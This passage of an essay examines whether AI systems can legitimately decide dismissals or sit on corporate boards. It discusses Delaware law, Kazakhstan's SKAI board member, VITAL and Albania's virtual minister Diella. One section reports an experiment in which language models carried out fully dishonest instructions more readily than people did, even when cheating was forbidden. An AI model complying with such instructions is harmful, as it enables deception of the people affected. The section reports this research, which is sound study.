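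Being open to the person's reply is the last of the three and the most promising. A manager who tells a driver "we think you inflated your fares" and then listens is still deciding. Under the International Labour Organization's 1982 convention on dismissal, employers in the countries that accepted it may not normally dismiss someone over conduct or performance before giving them a chance to answer the allegations. Where such a rule applies, hearing the reply is part of dismissing someone properly. The Amsterdam court was looking for something similar when it asked whether Uber had spoken to its drivers.

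In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo had acted unlawfully by using software that reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The system gave riders no chance to explain. A supervisor who asked why a rider had missed a shift would have learned the reason, but so would a chatbot. Anyone who argues that a person must make these decisions therefore needs a reason beyond the exchange of information.

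The defender can point to workers who respond by challenging the standard itself. Suppose a warehouse worker admits to missing a packing target but says it is unreasonable because it ignores the time needed to lift heavy boxes. A manager with enough authority can agree and change the target, while a program that applies it can only record the complaint or pass it on. But this difference depends on who holds the authority. Many human supervisors can't change targets either, and a company could let a program revise them. Most companies would hesitate to do so, because whoever sets the targets is starting to decide the company's purpose.

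### The manager as an instrument

Opponents of the constitutive claim can accept all of this and still see a manager as closer to a bookkeeper than to a judge. On their view, managers exist to serve the firm's aims, and the firm may replace them with something that serves those aims better. The philosopher James Moor took a similar position in his 1979 essay "Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?", reprinted in the anthology *Computer Ethics*. Moor thought that whether a computer should make a decision depends largely on how competent it proves to be, but that people should keep decisions about our basic goals and values for themselves. On that view, a computer that proved competent could decide a dismissal under an agreed standard.

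Workers have often wanted their managers to use less judgment in dismissals. Many unions have negotiated rules under which the last people hired are the first to go when a company cuts jobs. Managers following such a rule don't consider anyone's circumstances, which can produce harsh results, but the rule protects people from a supervisor's dislike. Hardly anyone denies that a layoff strictly by seniority is a proper dismissal, though it would not be one if dismissing someone required a manager's judgment. A worker whose supervisor has a grudge could also reasonably prefer to have a program decide.

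The argument from roles is also hard to apply to platform companies. On that argument, a function lapses when its holder stops judging, but on a platform there was no earlier holder. Uber's drivers never had a manager to lose to software, and the risk team in Kraków knew them only through data. Article 10 therefore creates a manager's role rather than preserving one, and its defenders have to show that the new role is worth paying for.

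The constitutive claim, that deciding is the work of the role, is weaker for dismissals than for rulings or awards. It holds where the law or a contract promises workers a hearing by someone who can still change their mind. In an at-will workplace with no such promise, anyone who opposes delegating the decision can argue only that a manager's judgment is worth keeping (step 5), and must give a reason to believe it.

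### What people do when a machine does it for them

One possible reason not to delegate dismissals to AI is that people behave better when they act in person. A manager who has to tell someone they are losing their job may hesitate over a weak case, whereas one who asks software to "reduce staff costs" never meets the people it selects.

Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a paper in *Nature* that reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In their main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more money for higher numbers, so lying paid. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a program do it and instructed the program in one of three ways:

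- **Rules:** they specified what the program should report for each roll.
- **Examples:** they chose honest or dishonest data for the program to learn from.
- **Goals:** they set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

About 95% of the participants who reported for themselves were honest, compared with around 75% of those who wrote rules for the program and between 12% and 16% of those who set it a goal. People cheated more through the program whether they chose to use it or were required to.

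The differences among the three methods are as informative as the comparison with acting in person. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" states the lie explicitly, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the program and avoid thinking about it. People lost restraint mostly because they could ask for a result without specifying the wrong that would produce it, and human managers have long given orders that way.

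In other studies in the same paper, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI agent. They did not consistently ask the AI to cheat more, but language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than people did, and many of the people refused. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance with dishonest instructions but usually did not eliminate it.

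This suggests that a person can restrain a bad dismissal at two points. The first is when an executive sets the aim. Article 10 does little there, because a reviewer at the end of the process cannot make the executive think harder at the start. A company could do more by requiring whoever configures the software to write out its grounds for dismissal, including the ones they would be embarrassed to read aloud. The second is when somebody carries out the order. A reviewer who can refuse may stop a dismissal that a program would have processed, so the directive's protection for people who override the software is one of its more valuable parts.

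The experiments differ from a workplace in several ways. Participants lied for small sums, and their lies harmed no identifiable person. Everyone could also tell which answer was honest, whereas it is often unclear whether a manager who hesitates to dismiss someone is being fair or avoiding an unpleasant conversation. If the worker is a bully, colleagues may wish the manager had hesitated less. The models in these studies are also old, and newer ones might refuse more often.

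The argument from restraint is about results. If a program dismissed exactly the people a conscientious manager would have dismissed, the manager's hesitation would have saved nobody's job. The findings therefore support keeping people involved while programs follow improper instructions too readily, but they would support it less if programs reliably refused such instructions. They do not show that a worker fairly dismissed by a program has lost anything. To show that, a defender of human involvement has to return to the worker's reply and argue that the worker had a claim to be heard by someone who could have been persuaded.

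## Company directors and software given a seat on the board

A company's executives report to a board of directors, a small group that shareholders elect to oversee the company. Even if managers only carry out a company's aims, somebody has to choose those aims, and company law gives much of that job to the board. In September 2025, Kazakhstan nevertheless put an AI program on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, and Albania named one as a minister that month.

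### What Delaware expects a board to decide

Delaware's rules matter well beyond the state because many large American companies are registered there. Under Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business and affairs are managed by its board or "under the direction of a board of directors". Most boards only direct, which means they choose the chief executive, approve the budget, vote on the largest transactions and leave nearly everything else to executives, who may leave some of it to software. An airline board that lets a program set ticket prices has delegated the pricing, but it can take the power back at its next meeting.

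A few decisions have to stay with the full board. The board may delegate almost all of its authority to committees of directors, as the open casebook H2O explains. But a committee may not approve a merger that shareholders must also vote on. The shareholders elected the whole board, and they are legally entitled to its opinion before they vote.

Courts also assume that directors have judged the matter. Under the business judgment rule, a judge normally won't ask whether a decision was wise if the directors were informed, acted honestly and had no personal interest in it. *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's own guide to its corporate law, describes this as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that the rule does not help directors who have abdicated their functions. Deference therefore depends on the directors having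 made a judgment, much as step 2 of the argument from roles requires the holder to have judged the matter. This supports only the weaker version, though, because a vote that loses the court's deference still counts as a vote and may survive the court's examination.

Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person and gives no reason. Section 141(a) gives shareholders some flexibility by letting a company's founding document assign the board's powers to some other "person or persons". That phrase could include another company, but hardly a program.

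### Relying on an AI analysis of a merger

Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and outside experts. The director must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care.

The section describes an outside expert as a "person", so a program probably doesn't qualify as one. Directors may still be protected if a bank or the finance director includes the program's analysis in a report. In that case, somebody should have checked that the program was suitable before the board saw its answer.

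Suppose a competitor offers $40 a share for a company whose shares trade at $32. An AI system reads the accounts, models the next ten years, estimates that the company is worth $34 to $39 a share, and recommends selling. The directors may rely on the estimate much as they would on a banker's. The recommendation is different because it involves judgments that belong to the board, such as whether shareholders should take $40 now or risk holding their shares for a new product that might make them worth $60.

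If the directors ask how the estimate changes when the product succeeds, argue about how likely that is, and then vote to sell, they have used the analysis to help them decide. They have abdicated if the chair announces that the system recommends selling and everyone agrees within five minutes, even if $40 is an excellent price. Resolving in advance to accept whatever the system recommends would not solve the problem. A board can decide to let software handle small purchases, but Delaware's merger law requires the board itself to approve the merger agreement.

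Directors who read only a two-page summary are harder to classify. They may understand the choice well enough to make it, particularly if they know the company. But the person or software that wrote the summary chose which risks to mention, and if the board never asks what was left out, it has let that person or software make part of the decision.

Delaware's best-known case on the subject, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), involved too little information rather than too much trust in an expert. The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, agreed after a two-hour meeting to sell it for $55 a share, well above the market price. They had not read the agreement and relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. The Delaware Supreme Court still found them grossly negligent. It held that section 141(e) did not protect them because the talk was not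 the kind of report they could reasonably rely on.

The finding of negligence passes the equal-accuracy test, because a good price did not excuse how the directors reached it. The remedy fails the test because it depended on the price. The court sent the case back for a judge to value the shares, and the directors would owe damages only if the value was more than $55. The following year the legislature let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness. The exemption doesn't cover bad faith, and courts have treated a deliberate refusal to do the job as bad faith. A board that knowingly approved whatever a program recommended could therefore be in more trouble than Trans Union's directors, who believed they were making the decision themselves.

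AI also makes this failure harder to see. Trans Union's directors had almost nothing in writing, but a program can produce a 200-page valuation overnight. A board with that document in its files looks well informed even if no one has read it. As with doctors who sign insurance denials, a court would do better to ask how long the directors spent on the question and whether anyone pressed for a different answer.

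### Kazakhstan's digital board member

Samruk-Kazyna owns much of Kazakhstan's state industry, including railways, energy and telecommunications. It has $96 billion in assets, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board.

On 26 September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan elected a program called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, its sovereign wealth fund. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) described it a week later as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. Developers built SKAI on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and gave it the fund's internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, said that "technology and people are starting to make decisions together".

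Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person to be a director. When an association of minority shareholders raised the appointment with the fund, the fund pointed to a separate law under which the government elects its board members. The lawyer Yersain Ospanov argues that this law establishes who chooses the directors but not who is eligible (Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*). That seems right, because the separate law expressly leaves the general company law in force wherever it has no rule of its own. The fund's reading would also allow the government to elect a company as a director.

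Even the fund is inconsistent about SKAI's status. It told the stock exchange that the government had elected SKAI as an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's later *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight board members but not as one of the four independent directors. The change makes sense because the fund supplied SKAI's information and one of the fund's companies runs the computers SKAI depends on. Yet Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* also describes SKAI as "a new tool", a term nobody would use for the other seven members.

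How SKAI votes is unclear. In 2025 the board held five meetings in person and 16 by absentee ballot, in which directors return their votes in writing, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election, so at least one of those six was by ballot. Ospanov asks who would sign such a ballot. If an employee did, that person either cast the vote or passed on a vote that the company law does not allow a program to have. The same article that restricts directorships to natural persons also forbids directors to delegate their functions.

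There is more information about SKAI's contributions than about its votes. At its first meeting, on 17 October 2025, it supplied figures showing that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and estimated that the fund would far exceed its procurement plan (Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025)). This is useful work, but a finance department could do it without a seat on the board. The fund says SKAI can also make decisions on each agenda item.

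Over the year the board approved a plan for 2026 to 2030, set the terms of bond issues, and decided on buying and selling stakes in companies. SKAI joined too late for some of these decisions, and there appears to be no public record of how it voted on the others, so nobody outside the fund can tell whether it has ever disagreed with the prime minister.

Nobody can hold SKAI liable if a deal it supported goes badly, because it has no legal personality and no assets. The other directors answer for their own votes. An employee who configured SKAI or signed for it might be responsible for a mistake, but the government did not elect that employee to the board. The government could remove SKAI to protect the fund in future, but that would not compensate anyone for the loss.

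Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund to get written promises of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision in which SKAI took part. The risk is probably small, because a director may challenge a decision only after voting against it or missing the meeting, and the only shareholder who could challenge one is the government that appointed SKAI. SKAI's vote would matter most if the seven people on the board split four to three, since it could turn a majority into a tie. A court might then have to rule on whether SKAI was legally a director.

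SKAI has the title of director, and perhaps a vote, but its documented work is assistance. IHC, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, used the more accurate title "AI Observer" when it gave a program called Aiden Insight a place in its boardroom. According to Ospanov, Aiden follows the discussion and offers analysis and proposals, much as SKAI does.

SKAI remained on the fund's board after a change of members in April 2026. On 1 December, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised ineffective boards at the fund and gave the government a month to prepare reforms. His criticism covered years of earlier reform efforts, so it is poor evidence about SKAI, but it suggests that a digital member had not solved the board's problems.

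### The Hong Kong fund

Samruk-Kazyna claimed a first only for its region. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital fund in Hong Kong, announced that it had given a board seat and a vote to VITAL, a program that assessed investments in companies working on ageing and disease. VITAL is still the usual example of an AI director, although it was not legally a director. The fund later said it had observer status. The human directors had agreed not to make an investment unless VITAL's analysis supported it.

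If the directors kept to that agreement, VITAL had considerable power without being a director. The arrangement was lawful for the same reason that a board may promise its bank not to borrow above a certain limit. The directors had limited their own choices, but they still had to judge whether to make each investment that VITAL's analysis supported. They would have stopped judging only if they had treated a favourable analysis as enough to decide the investment.

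### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government gave its software, Diella, a grander title than either company gave its own. Diella began as an assistant on a public services website, and in September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that would make public tenders free of corruption. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step.

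The legal documents gave Diella, the virtual minister, much less power. In one decree, President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister and made him responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. A second decree, which appointed the cabinet, dealt with Diella in one sentence. Neither decree gave Diella the power to award contracts, so any authority over its work, and responsibility for it, stayed with Rama.

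Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out these provisions. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces its announcement, in which the judges went through three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees:

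- **Laws and regulations:** the court may review general rules, but these provisions affected only the prime minister and created no new powers.
- **Disputes between state bodies:** the members of parliament were not a party to any such dispute, and no one had directly infringed their powers.
- **Eligibility for office:** the court may review whether someone can lawfully hold a constitutional office, but in this case there was no office-holder.

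The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it called the virtual minister, Diella, a program without legal capacity that is used to process data in public procurement. The court said that the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to Diella because it isn't a minister, and that there is no ministry because Diella has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

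The decrees therefore remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) points out, and the government can go on calling Diella a minister. The majority's reasoning is hard to fault as law, but the result is awkward. Because the title survived only by conferring no power, a government could have lost for giving a real person too much power but not for giving software an imposing name. As in *Pintarich*, where the tax office was not bound by its own letter because no official had made the decision in it, the state benefited from the absence of a human decision-maker. The outcome the dissenting judges favoured would at least have stopped the public from hearing that a minister was overseeing tenders.

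The opposition did get a declaration from the court that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, which the court derived from the rule of law. If an official awarded a road contract by signing whatever ranking Diella produced, a losing bidder could cite this declaration to argue that the official had transferred the decision to a tool. The court did not have to rule on whether parliament could authorise such a transfer by statute, as Australia's parliament has done with its deeming laws.

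Diella is a minister in title only, but it may have taken over some of the judging, depending on how procurement officials use it. An official who knows that the prime minister has advertised the system as incorruptible may find it hard to reject its ranking, even though legally free to do so.

### Companies as directors

All three cases rely on a rule that only people can hold the office, which is easy to present as a convention. Stephen Bainbridge and M. Todd Henderson, two American law professors, proposed in a 2014 article and a later book that companies should be able to hire a firm to serve as their board. (This is a different Henderson from the one who wrote about role-reversible judges.) Individual directors usually work part-time and may know little about the business beyond what its executives tell them. A specialised firm could send accountants, lawyers and industry experts, spend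 far more hours on the job, and build a reputation it would want to protect. Companies already hire firms rather than individuals to audit their accounts, so it is not obvious why a firm should not be allowed to direct them.

Delaware would have to amend section 141(b) to allow directors who are not natural persons, but its law on limited liability companies already lets one company manage another. English law has long allowed companies to serve as directors, provided at least one director is a natural person. In France, a company may sit on a board if it names a permanent representative, who bears the same liability as an ordinary director. Ospanov notes that in Kazakhstan a company can be a director in the Astana International Financial Centre, a business district in the capital with its own commercial law, but not under the law that applies in the rest of the country.

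These examples show that the idea of a board does not require every director to be human, so saying that directors are human by definition does not justify the natural-person rule. A legislature could therefore give SKAI a seat by amending one article, and its votes would then count.

This helps the case for AI directors less than it appears to, because a firm, unlike a program, has assets or insurance from which to pay the shareholders if it does the job badly. A firm also has people, and when it votes on a merger, some of them have presumably read the agreement and discussed whether to accept it. Bainbridge and Henderson want to use firms to bring more and better human judgment to boards.

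One of the two differences can exist without the other. A company with generous insurance and no employees except a secretary could sit on the board of an airline and have a program cast its votes. English law might allow this, since the airline has human directors as well. If the program makes a careless decision, the airline's shareholders have someone to sue and money to collect, so the accountability claim is satisfied. But nobody at the company has considered anything it voted on. Anyone who still objects to this director, even if its votes are as good as a careful person's, has to rely on the constitutive claim.

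France's permanent representative requirement ensures that a person attends board meetings and is liable, but not that the person thinks about the decisions. A representative who always voted as the program recommended would decide in name only, like a medical director who signs denials in batches.

Anyone who makes this objection also has to explain who loses from the arrangement. The airline's shareholders elected the company to the board. If they believed that experienced people would consider each vote, they have the same complaint as the entrants in the story prize. If they knew about the program and preferred it, they chose to give up the directors' judgment, and because shareholders mostly want a good return, many of them would be right not to miss it. A defender of the objection could answer that boards also decide what a company should try to achieve, which affects employees and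 customers who did not vote, but those people have little say over human directors either.

Samruk-Kazyna is different because its money belongs to the public. The government elected SKAI on behalf of about 20 million people, who could not sell their shares if they disliked the choice. They have a good claim to know how their directors voted and why. The fund could partly meet that claim by publishing SKAI's votes and reasons, and the name of whoever signs its ballots.
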